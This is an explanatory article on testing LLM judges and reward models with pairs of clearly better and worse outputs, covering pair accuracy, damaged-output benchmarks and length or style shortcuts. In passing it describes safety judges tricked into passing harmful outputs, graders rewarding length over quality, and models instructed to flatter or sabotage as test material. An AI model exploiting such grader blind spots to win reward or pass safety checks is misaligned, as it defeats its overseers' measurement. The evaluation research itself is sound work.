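# Validating automated graders with pairs of clearly different quality

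## What automated graders are and why they are tested on obvious pairs

An automated grader is a model or program that scores or ranks the outputs of other models. Developers use graders because human reading is slow and expensive. A team comparing two chatbots on 5,000 questions can rarely pay experts to read 10,000 answers, but it can have another language model grade them in an afternoon. Anyone who relies on these grades in place of human judgments needs evidence that the grader responds to quality. One simple test is to give the grader pairs of outputs in which one is plainly better and count how often it prefers that one.

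### Judges and reward models

A judge is a language model prompted to score an output or to choose between outputs. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, a position paper by Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), the judge receives the output, a criterion such as fluency or safety, and sometimes a reference answer. It returns a score, a ranking or a label, and it can add an explanation or suggestions for improvement. The explanation is weak evidence that the verdict is right, since judges often produce coherent and plausible text when they are wrong.

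A reward model is a model trained on preferences to give an output a number. Its training data consist of prompts with two responses each, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, use the standard formula, which goes back to the statisticians Bradley and Terry. If the model gives outputs A and B the numbers r(A) and r(B), then

P(A is better than B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

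Training adjusts the model until it assigns high probability to the choices in the data. That probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 5 for output A and 3 for output B imply an 88% chance that A is better, and so do rewards of −1 and −3. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, note that this kind of training does not fix the absolute scores, so a reward of 5 on its own does not show that an output is good.

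Graders also differ in how many outputs they see at once. A pointwise grader scores one output by itself, while a pairwise grader sees two and picks the better one. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) uses both formats, with its pointwise judges scoring on a fixed scale such as 1 to 10. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for 10 outputs to 4,950 for 100. Pointwise scoring of 100 outputs takes only 100 calls, but Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) warned in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that it may miss subtle differences. Both kinds of grader can be tested on pairs. The validator has a pointwise grader score each output separately and treats the higher-scoring output as the one it prefers.

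### Where graders are used

Benchmarks are the most familiar use of automated graders. *L2-Bench* (2026), which measures how well language models handle second-language education, uses a judge to score every response on each criterion. Companies use judges such as Llama Guard as safety guardrails that classify user inputs and model responses as harmful or harmless. Reward models supply the training signal in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a language model learns to produce outputs that score well. Developers also use graders to filter training data and for best-of-N selection, which means generating N outputs for one prompt and keeping the one the grader scores highest.

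A faulty grader can put the wrong model at the top of a benchmark. In training, the new model learns the grader's mistakes. Safety testing is probably the most worrying use, because a judge that passes harmful answers gives an unsafe model a reassuring score. Chehbouni and colleagues cite experiments in which small changes to the outputs led safety judges to classify up to 100% of harmful outputs as harmless.

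*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay grading, found two models whose scores correlated equally well with human scores but differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. A school with a fixed pass mark could pass or fail the same pupil depending on which model it used.

### Quality gaps and pair accuracy

A hypothetical judge scores summaries of research papers from 1 to 10. One of the papers reports that a drug lowered blood pressure in a trial of 240 patients, but had no effect in patients over 70. Summary A gives both findings and the size of the trial. Summary B states that the drug raised blood pressure and worked best in patients over 70. Summary C matches A but leaves out the number of patients. A few experts, using their own 10-point scale, give A a 9, B a 2 and C an 8.

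The quality gap of a pair is how much better one output is than the other on a stated scale. It is 7 points between A and B, and 1 point between A and C. A and B form an extreme-contrast pair, meaning two outputs for the same task whose quality gap is large and known in advance. A and C form a close pair, whose quality gap is small. The scale has to come from a source other than the grader being tested, or the test is circular.

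Discrimination is a grader's ability to put the better output above the worse one. Pair accuracy measures it as the share of pairs the grader orders correctly. For a grader that returns scores, *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes the usual rule, which counts a pair as correct if the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one. Suppose the summary grader scores 50 extreme-contrast pairs. It scores the better summary higher in 46 pairs, the worse one higher in 3, and both the same in 1. Its pair accuracy is 46/50, or 92%, with the tie counted as a miss. Pair accuracy does not measure the gap between the two scores, so scores of 9 and 2 count the same as scores of 6 and 5.

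A grader that guesses will pick the better output of a pair 50% of the time when ties are not allowed, and less often when it has more outputs to choose from. Malik and colleagues mostly set one correct response against three incorrect ones, which lowers the guessing rate to 25%, so a score of 60% is much more impressive there than on pairs.

### Why a failure counts for more than a pass

A summary grader that responds to quality at all should rank A above B. If it repeatedly fails to, and the validator has ruled out a mistake in the pairs or the procedure, there is little reason to trust its scores for any purpose, including telling A from C.

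A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure, because a grader can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. If the faithful summaries happen to be longer, a grader that rewards length will pass. Length is then a shortcut, a feature that lets a grader pick the better output without assessing quality. A grader may also assess quality crudely, catching a reversed finding but missing an exaggerated one. Passing is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that a grader works.

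An invented example illustrates the asymmetry between passing and failing. Of 200 candidate graders, 100 work and 100 are faulty. Working graders pass the test 99% of the time, and faulty ones pass 60% of the time by relying on shortcuts. Of the 159 graders that pass, 99 work, so a pass raises the chance that a grader works from 50% to about 62%. Of the 41 that fail, only 1 works, so a failure cuts the chance to about 2%. The value of a pass depends heavily on how the validator made the pairs. If the validator builds better pairs, with fewer shortcuts, and only 10% of faulty graders pass, then a pass raises the chance to about 91%.

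Malik and colleagues compared the benchmark scores of 113 reward models with their results in best-of-N selection, where the reward model chooses among 16 outputs per prompt, and found a correlation of 0.87. But in RLHF runs with 17 reward models, those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced language models of about the same quality. Some of the top scorers often did not help at all, because they came from a different model lineage than the language model being trained. Malik and colleagues conclude that high benchmark accuracy is necessary for good RLHF training but does not guarantee it. Their benchmark is deliberately hard, so a high score on a test with only obvious pairs guarantees even less.

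The obvious test is still worth running because it takes so little effort. Nobody needs a panel of cardiologists to establish that a summary that reverses a trial's main finding is worse than one that reports it correctly. Experts may disagree about close pairs, so a mismatch between grader and label could mean that the label is wrong. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), a study of automated physics marking, recommends treating a model's scores as descriptive aids wherever human markers fail to agree. People do agree on extreme-contrast pairs, so a wrong verdict there is fairly direct evidence of a problem with the grader.

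### The origin of the method in psychological testing

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. They cannot observe anxiety or attitudes directly, so they have no known values to check a test's scores against. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, gave the standard account of how to validate such tests. They called the attribute a test is supposed to reflect a "construct", and argued that researchers should derive predictions from their understanding of the construct and then check them. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies the same idea to language-model benchmarks, where "reasoning" is as hard to observe directly as personality.

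One check that Cronbach and Meehl describe is to compare groups that ought to differ. The psychologists Thurstone and Chave showed that church members and non-churchgoers scored differently on their scale of attitudes toward the church. Attendance is not the same as attitude, since some people go to church for the company. But if the two groups had scored alike, the result would have "seriously challenged the test", in Cronbach and Meehl's words.

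This is now called known-groups validity, meaning that a test should separate groups that are known to differ. Health researchers use it routinely. *Understanding the measurement relationship between EQ-5D-5L, PROMIS-29 and PROPr*, a comparison of health questionnaires, checks whether each one separates people with a health condition from people without. In *Exercise*, a teaching page about a quality-of-life questionnaire for heart failure, the statistician Martin Bland explains that separating patients from healthy people is evidence of construct validity but not of criterion validity, which would require a direct measure of quality of life. Having heart failure is only a reason to expect a lower quality of life.

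The analogy with graders is imperfect in one respect, because Cronbach and Meehl expected only a coarse match between test and group. Many non-churchgoers think well of the church, so they regarded too close a match as a sign that something was wrong. The validator chooses the two outputs in an extreme-contrast pair for their difference in quality, so there is no such overlap and a good grader should get nearly all of the pairs right. Cronbach and Meehl's suspicion of very good results still applies, though, because a grader can also get a perfect score by using a shortcut.

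A closer precedent may be another procedure in the same article, in which the researcher creates a difference and checks whether the scores show it. Cronbach and Meehl mention Porteus, who found that patients did worse on his maze test after brain operations but not on conventional verbal tests, and took this as evidence that the maze was the better measure of planning. *GAUGE* (2026) applies the same logic to software agents, running one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 12 configurations. Four of these are impaired by faulty settings, such as an output limit so low that the agent's messages break off midway. An evaluation method that works has to rank those four below the other eight. Comparing leading models could not have provided this check, because none of them is bad enough.

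### Agreement with human labels and repeat consistency

Most studies of judges check something other than performance on obvious pairs. Chehbouni and colleagues describe seven kinds of construct validity and argue that the field has concentrated on two. The main one is convergent validity, which in practice means correlation with human scores. The other is face validity, or whether the results look plausible. Researchers have put far more work into reliability, especially test-retest reliability, which is whether a judge's scores stay stable when the measurement is repeated. This assessment comes from a broad reading of well-known papers, not a systematic count, but it fits what individual studies report. A test on obvious pairs fits best under hypothesis validity, one of the less studied kinds on their list, which covers whether measurements support what people already know about the construct.

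*L2-Bench* is a typical case of validation by agreement. Its judge matched human labels with 92.3% accuracy over 326 criteria and reached a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.746, which the paper treats as strong validity evidence. Agreement is real evidence, and it covers ordinary outputs, which a test on obvious pairs does not, but it can be no better than the labels. Chehbouni and colleagues examined three judge studies that used SummEval, a benchmark of summaries with human ratings. Only one gave its judge the definition of fluency that the human raters had used. Another gave no definition, and the third wrote its own. High agreement can also come from the surface form of the text rather than its quality. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a predictor that uses only surface form, and it reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in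 five public datasets.

Repeat consistency is easier to measure but establishes less. If the summary grader gave every summary a 7, it would be perfectly consistent but useless. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study of two small judges whose results were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of a human panel. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that averaging repeated calls makes the score more stable but not more accurate.

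Chen and colleagues measured both properties in seven judges across four domains. Some of their edits to scientific claims changed only the wording, while others changed the meaning, for example by turning "may improve performance in this basin" into a statement about all basins. Human annotators confirmed that the meaning-changing edits changed the correct verdict. The judges kept their verdict in 94.5% of the cases where they should have kept it, but changed it in only 31.9% of the cases where they should have changed it.

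## Building pairs with a large and known quality gap

Anyone building an extreme-contrast pair can control which output is better much more easily than how much better it is. Changing a number in a summary almost always makes the summary worse, but it may lower the quality by 1 point if the number is a publication year and by 7 points if it is the main result. Researchers make these pairs in five main ways: they take outputs from a strong and a weak model, prompt one model to write both well and badly, pair a right answer with a wrong one, make a model misbehave, or damage a good output.

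### Pairs of separately written outputs

The easiest method is to give the same task to a strong model and a weak one and label the strong model's output as better. This assumes that the strong model does better on every task, but the evidence that it is stronger is usually an average over many tasks. If it writes the better summary for 90 papers out of 100, 10 labels are wrong and a perfect grader scores 90%. Wrong labels are most likely on easy papers, which both models may summarise well. The two models' outputs also tend to differ in length and formatting, so a grader could use those differences to pick the right output without judging its quality. Someone has to read the pairs and discard those with a small quality gap, which adds to the work.

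One model can write both outputs if it is prompted for a good one and a bad one. This removes some differences in style, but it assumes that the model can write badly on request. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) checks this assumption for each sample. The software prompts a model for a text at each level of a grading scale, and a second model checks the level. If the text misses its target, the software tries again at a higher temperature, which makes the output more random.

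In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote one response that satisfied a grading criterion and one that violated it, and the researchers inspected the pairs by hand. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, then assessed each response separately. Its verdict changed in the intended direction in only 37.7% of 493 pairs, stayed the same in 39.6%, and changed in the wrong direction in 17.8%. An insensitive judge would explain the unchanged verdicts. The changes in the wrong direction are harder to explain, and a validator who sees that many has reason to reread the pairs before attributing them to the judge.

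When anyone can check a task's answer, as with a sum or a program that must pass tests, a verified correct answer can be paired with a verified wrong one without expert opinion. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used something similar in *DHP Benchmark*, where four-sentence stories each come with a right and a wrong ending. The graders they tested did better on these stories than on any of the other five datasets. The method assumes that the grader should reward correctness most. A wrong answer after nine sound steps may be a better explanation than a right answer reached by luck, so the grading instructions have to specify which counts as better.

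For graders of behaviour, developers can instruct or train a model to do something undesirable, such as flattering the user, and pair its conversations with those of the ordinary model. Anthropic tested its evaluation tool Bloom this way, and *GAUGE* applies the same logic with sabotaged software agents. This method assumes that the behaviour appears in every conversation with the altered model and in none with the ordinary one. But a model told to flatter has little occasion to do so when a user asks for a train time. The validator therefore has to read the transcripts and keep only the pairs in which the behaviour appears in just one of the two conversations.

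### Damaging a good output

Controlled damage adds a known error to a good output. The two versions share their topic and most of their wording, so a grader has little to respond to except the error. The idea is older than language-model judges. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (2021) defined 34 kinds of edit across six text-generation tasks and tied each to a criterion. For example, removing words such as "the" and "of" makes a text less fluent, so its fluency score should fall.

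Simple rules can do the editing. *BabelJudge* (2026) uses five: cut the last sentences, shuffle the sentences, change numbers, delete names, or pad the text with repeated sentences. A severity setting controls the amount of damage. The rules cost almost nothing to run and work in any language, because they use only surface features such as spaces, punctuation and digits. But they don't account for meaning, so changing a number could alter the publication year rather than the main result.

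A language model can target the main result, though it does not always make the intended edit. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo damage answers, for example by removing a critical fact, negating a fact or changing a number. Sometimes the model made the wrong kind of edit or described an error it had not put into the answer, so graduate students sorted every edit as valid, invalid or harmless. The finished set has 2,400 altered answers, including 516 with harmless changes that should not lower a grader's score. Even on this checked set, the graders of 2024 missed more than half of the damage on average.

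*LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) adds a check before the editing. An annotator first reads the source document and the original summary, and discards the summary if it has any flaw. 58% of the originals passed. A model then writes many small edits, and the same annotator labels each one as consistent with the source, inconsistent or borderline. In the finished benchmark, SummEdits, 37% of the edited summaries were still consistent. The researchers wanted both kinds, but a validator who assumed that every edit did damage would have been wrong more than a third of the time. The procedure is also cheap, because the annotator already knows the document when labelling the edits. Adding a new subject area cost about $300, compared with an estimated $6,000 using an older method.

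Another way to build a pair is to damage the source and leave the output unchanged. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) changes a fact in every passage that supports an answer, which makes a correct answer wrong. Because the answer's text does not change, a grader cannot detect the error from length or style. This method suits a pointwise grader, which can score the same answer once with each version of the source.

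Long agent transcripts take the most work to damage, since a change in one message has to fit all the later ones. Dev and colleagues used one model to plan the edits, another to make them and a third to keep track of the altered story. People still had to correct 14 of the 16 damaged transcripts, mainly because the safety guardrails of the editing model, GPT-4o, interfered with the edits. The damaged short answers in the same study needed no corrections.

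### DHP: damage at several levels and a statistical test

The DHP (Discernment of Hierarchical Perturbation) benchmark is one of the more systematic uses of controlled damage. Wang and colleagues took 100 items from each of six datasets covering summaries, story endings, question answering and translation. They damaged the reference texts at the character, word and sentence levels, with minor and major versions where the text was long enough. In a news summary of about 340 characters, minor damage deleted 10 characters and major damage deleted 50. At the word level, GPT-4 Turbo replaced names and figures with fictional ones or added grammatical errors. At the sentence level, they shuffled the sentences by rule or had GPT-4 Turbo insert reworded repetitions.

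Each grader scored the original and the damaged texts separately, five times per criterion, and Wang and colleagues averaged the scores. They then applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test:

1. For each item, subtract the damaged text's score from the original's.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their sign.
3. Add up the ranks of the positive differences and compare the sum with what chance would give.

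The result is a p-value, the probability of a sum at least that high if the damage made no difference to the scores. Only differences within an item matter, so a harsh grader and a lenient one do equally well if both mark the damaged text down.

A summary gets scores for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, and each has its own p-value. To combine them, Wang and colleagues asked ten experts which criterion each kind of damage should hurt most, and turned the votes into weights w that add up to 1. The combined p-value and the discernment score D are

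p = 1 / (w₁/p₁ + w₂/p₂ + … + w_M/p_M)

D = log(p) / log(0.05)

D equals 1 when p is 0.05 and 2 when p is 0.0025. Suppose the weights are 0.4 for coherence, 0.1 for consistency and 0.5 for fluency. A grader with p-values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.01 on these criteria gets a combined p of 0.019 and a D of 1.32. Another grader also gives the damaged text a lower score, but for consistency rather than fluency, so its p-values are 0.2, 0.01 and 0.5 and its D is only 0.86. Llama 3 8B showed this kind of confusion between criteria on the translation tasks.

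Most of the graders had an average D above 1, and GPT-4 Turbo did best overall. Summaries of scientific articles were the hardest, and every model except GPT-4 Turbo fell below 1 on them for at least one kind of damage. All of these models are now old, so the scores are a poor guide to current graders.

The main weakness of D is that it measures the strength of the evidence for a difference, not how often the grader is right. If a grader scores the original 1 point higher in 60 pairs and 1 point lower in the other 40, its pair accuracy is only 60%, yet the Wilcoxon test gives a p-value of about 0.02 and D is about 1.26. D also rises with the number of pairs. A validator can use the DHP damage, but should report pair accuracy alongside D.

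### RankJudge: one flaw in one turn

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to whole conversations about a document, which may be a machine-learning paper, a biomedical text or a company's annual report. One conversation in each pair has a single flaw in one of the assistant's turns. The seven types of flaw include inventing an answer, contradicting an earlier turn and refusing a question that the document answers. A judge gets credit only if it identifies all three of the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw.

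Tang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write the good and flawed conversations separately, from matching outlines, rather than edit the flaw into a copy of the good one. When the flaw is the only difference, a judge can find it by comparing the texts, without assessing the rest. If the flaw is an invented answer, the user in both conversations asks a question that the document does not answer, and the assistant in the good conversation says so. The flawed turn must also match the other turns in length and tone.

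GPT-5.5 then checked the pairs, using a prompt that stated the intended flaw. It checked whether the outlines made sense, whether the flaw appeared in the right turn and nowhere else, and whether the document supported every other factual claim. Of 1,200 pairs, 821 passed. The pass rate depended heavily on the type of flaw. No invented answers or needless refusals failed the check for the flaw itself, but 130 of 174 disorganised answers did. Mildly reshuffled answers were still clear, while heavily reshuffled ones tended to lose or distort facts, which is a different kind of flaw.

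Tang and colleagues applied three more filters, which left 652 pairs. They removed 118 pairs on which all 21 judges had the same result, 17 that people had marked as ambiguous or mislabelled in an audit of 120, and the hardest 5% of the rest, where label errors were most common. The judges' Elo ratings on the final set ranged from 762 to 1,959. A judge rated 400 points above another has ten times the odds of judging the same pair correctly, so the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had nearly a thousand times the odds of the worst.

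RankJudge is a good model for how to make pairs but not for which pairs to keep. The flaws in its pairs are subtle by design, so it is clear which side of a pair is better, but the gap may be modest. A test on obvious pairs also needs the pairs that every judge gets right, which are useless for ranking judges. RankJudge's filter for unanimous results removed 52 of the 156 invented-answer pairs that had passed the automated checks. A validator could reuse such pairs after confirming that the unanimous verdict was correct.

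### Who certifies that the gap is large

The way a pair is built shows at most which output is better, not by how much. Checking both outputs against an objective answer shows that one is right and the other wrong. Human readers can establish the size of the gap if they score both outputs on a stated scale, but they are the most expensive option, so it is tempting to use another model instead.

However, estimates of a pair's quality gap vary from model to model. Tang and colleagues had all 21 judges score each conversation in the same 100 pairs separately, from 1 to 10. The average difference between the good and the flawed conversation was more than 4 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and less than 1 point for the three weakest judges.

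In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) tested whether damage levels set by a model can replace human scores. The model rewrote reference texts at levels from 0 (a paraphrase) to 5 (a severe fabrication), producing a quality ladder, a series of versions with known steps in quality. They ranked automatic metrics by how well each tracked the levels, then compared this ranking with one based on human scores. For question answering in Czech and Slovak, the two rankings correlated above 0.9 in several set-ups. For news summaries, the correlation was 0.83 in one set-up with Qwen 3 30B and 0.04 in one with Llama 3.3 70B. Anyone validating a summary grader should therefore not rely on such levels without a human check.

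The problem gets worse when the certifier and the grader come from the same model family. Suppose each of 100 pairs contains a damaged summary, and models from this family detect the damage in only 80. The certifier rejects the other 20 pairs because it finds no damage in them. The grader then gets all 80 remaining pairs right and scores 100%. On the full set, it would have got those 80 right and about half of the other 20 by chance, for an accuracy of about 90%. The certifier has removed the pairs that would have revealed the grader's errors. Telling the certifier which flaw was intended, as in RankJudge, makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

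The model that writes the pairs can distort the result too. GPT-5.5 ranked second among the RankJudge judges on pairs it had written. Tang and colleagues then had Claude Opus 4.7 write a smaller set, of which 131 pairs passed the checks. GPT-5.5 fell to seventh place, and Claude Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The order of the other 19 judges hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.979. That is reassuring for a leaderboard, but someone validating a single grader cares only about that grader's result. In DHP, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the model-made damage and also ranked first, so the design cannot show whether it was simply the best grader.

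Eigler and colleagues consider circularity a critical problem mainly when the same model is both judge and generator. Validators can avoid this by having a model from a different developer than the judge's write the damaged versions, and by having people check the pairs.

### How extreme the contrast should be

Pairing a good summary with a page of random words gives the largest possible quality gap, and only a broken grader would get it wrong. A few such pairs are worth running first because they can reveal bugs, such as code that reverses the scoring scale. Passing this test shows almost nothing else, because a grader can recognise gibberish without looking at the source paper.

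Extreme damage can also fail to lower quality on the criterion it is meant to test. *YESciEval* (D'Souza, Babaei Giglou and Münch, 2025) damages answers to scientific questions in both a subtle and an extreme way for each of nine criteria. The extreme damage for correctness inserts sports news, and Llama 3.1 8B still gave these answers more than 4 out of 5 for correctness. The grader was clearly too lenient, but the pair is also flawed, because the scientific claims in the answer are as correct as before. Inserting sports news is a better test of how a grader handles relevance. The subtle damage for completeness deletes the last sentence, which may contain nothing important.

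A fluent output with a wrong central claim is a better choice for the weaker output in a pair. Anyone who knows the source will see a large gap in quality, but a grader that responds only to good prose will miss it. The validator can widen the gap by adding more errors and leaving the prose otherwise unchanged. In SummEdits, the average accuracy of the models tested rose from 59.2% on summaries with one type of error to 74.1% on those with four, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy also depended on the type of error, at 69.7% for inserted negations and 61.4% for altered names and phrases.

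The pairs should cover every criterion the grader scores and every kind of input it will be used on. A test on news would not have revealed the difficulty that most DHP graders had with scientific summaries. Dev and colleagues found that judges were reliable on two safety benchmarks with yes-or-no verdicts, but much less so when they scored school essays from 1 to 6.

### A hundred pairs for the summary grader

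A validator could divide 100 pairs for the hypothetical summary grader as follows, with the blood-pressure trial from the previous section as the example.

| Damage | Pairs | The worse summary | What the expert confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted findings | 30 | Gives the aim, the method and the 240 patients, but no results | The missing findings are the main ones |
| Reversed conclusions | 30 | States that the drug raised blood pressure and worked best in patients over 70 | No sentence still gives the true result |
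| Invented results | 25 | Replaces the real findings with a fall in strokes, which the trial never measured | The paper contains no such result |
| Wrong paper | 15 | Accurately summarises a trial of another blood-pressure drug | The two papers have different findings |

The wrong-paper pairs get the smallest share because they are the easiest, but they are worth including because a grader that ignores the source can't tell which summary is better. Both are well written and accurate about some paper. Omissions need the most care. Leaving out the number of patients lowered the score by only 1 point in the earlier example, so the damaged summary has to omit the main findings. Replacing them with true details about the method keeps the length about the same.

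The validator starts with about 87 papers and a summary of each. If 58% of the summaries pass an expert's check, as in SummEdits, 50 good ones remain. The validator makes the wrong-paper pairs just by swapping summaries between papers. The damaged summaries for the other 85 pairs come from a model made by a different developer than the grader's. If 68% of them pass automated checks, as in RankJudge, the model has to write about 125. The expert then scores both summaries in each pair and keeps the pair only if the good one gets at least 8 out of 10 and the damaged one at most 3. A second expert can score a fifth of the pairs to check that the labels do not depend on one person. If a paper takes 20 minutes to read and a damaged summary 2 minutes to check, the first expert needs about 34 hours.

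The 50 papers should reflect what the grader will see in use, including long papers, different fields and studies that found no effect. Each kind of damage should appear in every field. If all the reversed conclusions came from medical papers, a low score on them could be due to the field. The four kinds of damage affect only content, so a grader that scores clarity needs extra pairs, for example with shuffled sentences. It helps to write down the rules for each kind of edit before making any edits. *MAWILE* (2026), a workbench for testing judges, requires every type of edit to come with a statement of where it applies, how the verdict should change and how to validate the result.

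## Checking that quality, and not length or style, separates the pairs

A faithful summary of a drug trial tends to be longer than a bad one because it includes the results, the size of the trial and the exceptions. If a stronger model wrote it, it is probably more fluent and better formatted too. These differences often grow with the quality gap, so pairs with a large gap are especially easy to rank correctly by length or style alone.

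*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes an example with three answers about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment that illustrates quantum superposition. One reward model scored the correct answer 4.48. A second answer, which wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement", scored 4.47. A third answer repeated the error but added a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, and it scored 4.66.

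Easy pairs may even teach reward models to favour longer responses. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) tracked how confidently a reward model ranked the pairs in its training data. In most of the easy pairs, which the model ranked correctly with high confidence, the preferred response was longer. In the great majority of its confident mistakes, the model favoured the longer response.

### Length and quality in JudgmentBench

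*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely length and quality go together in legal work. It used 30 tasks from a private collection owned by Harvey, a legal AI company. The tasks included drafting a checklist for closing a share purchase and answering the arguments in a brief. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 50 answers at each of three quality levels: excellent, good and intermediate. The prompts differed only in the level they requested for six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance.

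To check that the levels were distinguishable, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare adjacent ones and told it not to reward verbosity by itself. It preferred excellent to good in 69 of 100 comparisons, and good to intermediate in 67. Other ways of creating the levels, such as using models of different sizes, produced up to 90% agreement. Yang and colleagues rejected those because they wanted to compare two evaluation methods, and both would score near the maximum if the comparisons were too easy. A validator who needs extreme-contrast pairs would instead choose the ways of creating levels that produce the highest agreement.

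Fifty-one lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience used two methods on different tasks. They either scored outputs with a rubric, a list of criteria worth points, or chose the better of two outputs. When they chose between two outputs, they preferred the higher level 66.9% of the time. When they used rubrics, the higher level got the higher score only 54.2% of the time, with ties counted as half. Choosing was also faster, at a median of 1.9 minutes per judgment compared with 4.7 for rubric scoring. One reason for the weak rubric results may be that about three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties. All eight judges that Yang and colleagues tested also did better with pairwise choices than with rubrics.

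However, the higher-level output was nearly always the longer one. In the median task, excellent outputs were about twice as long as intermediate ones. A program that always picked the longer output would have picked the higher-level one in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons, far more often than the lawyers did and more often than the best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, which had a win rate of 0.890. The win rate alone therefore does not show whether Claude Opus 4.8 is better than the lawyers at recognising good legal work or just has a stronger preference for long answers.

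GPT-5.4-mini recovered the intended order more often than the larger GPT-5.4, with win rates of 0.702 and 0.599, but this may be partly because it relied more on surface features. Yang and colleagues tried to predict the choices of both models and the lawyers from features such as word count, sentence length and the number of headings. The AUC was 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.67 for the lawyers and 0.57 for GPT-5.4, where guessing gives 0.50.

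### What happened when the worse output was longer

Yang and colleagues then reversed the difference in length. They kept each excellent output and had the model write a new, longer version of the lower-level one. If the excellent output had w_E words and the other had w_B, the target for the new version was

T = 2w_E − w_B

This reverses the length gap, making the worse output longer than the better one by the same number of words. For example, if the excellent output had 1,400 words and the good one 1,000, the good one's new target was 1,800. Twelve of the lawyers came back and made 300 comparisons, each matched to a pair they had already judged.

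| Comparison | Number | Preferred excellent, original lengths | Preferred excellent, reversed lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

To estimate how much of the original preference was associated with length, Yang and colleagues assumed that it has two parts. L is the part that goes with length, and Q is everything else. Both count in favour of the excellent output in the original pairs, but L counts against it after the reversal:

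before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L

L is half the difference between 70.3% and 43.7%, or 13.3 percentage points, which leaves 7.0 points for Q. The original advantage above chance was 20.3 points, so about 66% of it was associated with length. The 95% confidence interval for that share is wide, from about 44% to 94%.

It also assumes that being longer helps the excellent output exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that nothing else changes. Yang and colleagues reply that length may be part of quality in law, where a good answer covers edge cases and competing interpretations. They also note that rewriting an output to a target length can change its quality in other ways. An intermediate answer expanded from 1,000 to 1,800 words may cover points it had missed, in which case the lawyers who preferred it could have been right. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward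 Model in RLHF* (2025) similarly concedes that people often favour more detailed answers, which are naturally longer.

The 66% therefore does not measure bias, but it does show that a validator using the original pairs could not have told a good legal grader from one that only counted words. The reply is also weaker for extreme-contrast pairs, because the validator can choose an error that extra words do not fix. For example, a summary that reports a rise in blood pressure instead of a fall is still wrong even if it describes the trial's method at length.

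### Pairs from a strong and a weak model

Features other than length can also stand in for quality. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) studied judges on mathematics problems, where answers are clearly right or wrong. Eight open models answered problems from three datasets, then judged pairs of answers, deciding whether both, neither or only one was right, and which one. The models are old, so their accuracy means little now, but the pattern of their errors is still instructive.

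Stephan and colleagues looked at the problems that one model got right and the other got wrong. The accuracy of the four large judges followed the gap in general ability between the two models, measured as the difference between their scores on the whole dataset. This gap accounted for more than three quarters of the variation in accuracy between model pairs (r² > 0.78). Accuracy sometimes approached 100% when the stronger model was right, but it was often below 20% when the weaker model was right, which is worse than guessing among the four possible verdicts. A judge that checks the mathematics should do about equally well in both cases.

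They attribute the low accuracy to stronger models writing more convincingly and judges responding partly to the writing. To support this, they trained simple classifiers on word choice and on sequences of parts of speech, such as a noun followed by a verb. These classifiers predicted about 70% to 75% of the judges' verdicts without analyzing any of the reasoning. Problem difficulty may also explain some of the low accuracy, because a problem that the stronger model gets wrong is likely to be hard for the judge as well.

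Style is a serious confound in pairs made from a strong and a weak model. Suppose a validator collects 100 problems on which exactly one of the two models is right, and the stronger one is right on 85. A grader that recognises the stronger model's style and always picks its answer scores 85% without checking any calculations. If the validator keeps only those 85 pairs, the same grader scores 100%. The other 15 pairs are valuable because that grader gets all of them wrong. A validator who uses two source models should deliberately collect such pairs and report accuracy on them separately.

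The same habit does little harm when the aim is only to rank models. Stephan and colleagues found that the large judges consistently identified the better of two models over a whole dataset. But the judges were too unreliable on individual answers to be useful for choosing the right one, which a grader must do in best-of-N selection.

### Two conditions for a valid judge

These results suggest testing a grader in two directions, and Chen and colleagues turn this into a definition. Let J(x) be the judge's verdict on a text x, and let T be an edit to it. A valid judge has to meet two conditions:

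1. If T leaves the correct verdict unchanged, then J(Tx) = J(x).
2. If T changes the correct verdict, then J(Tx) ≠ J(x).

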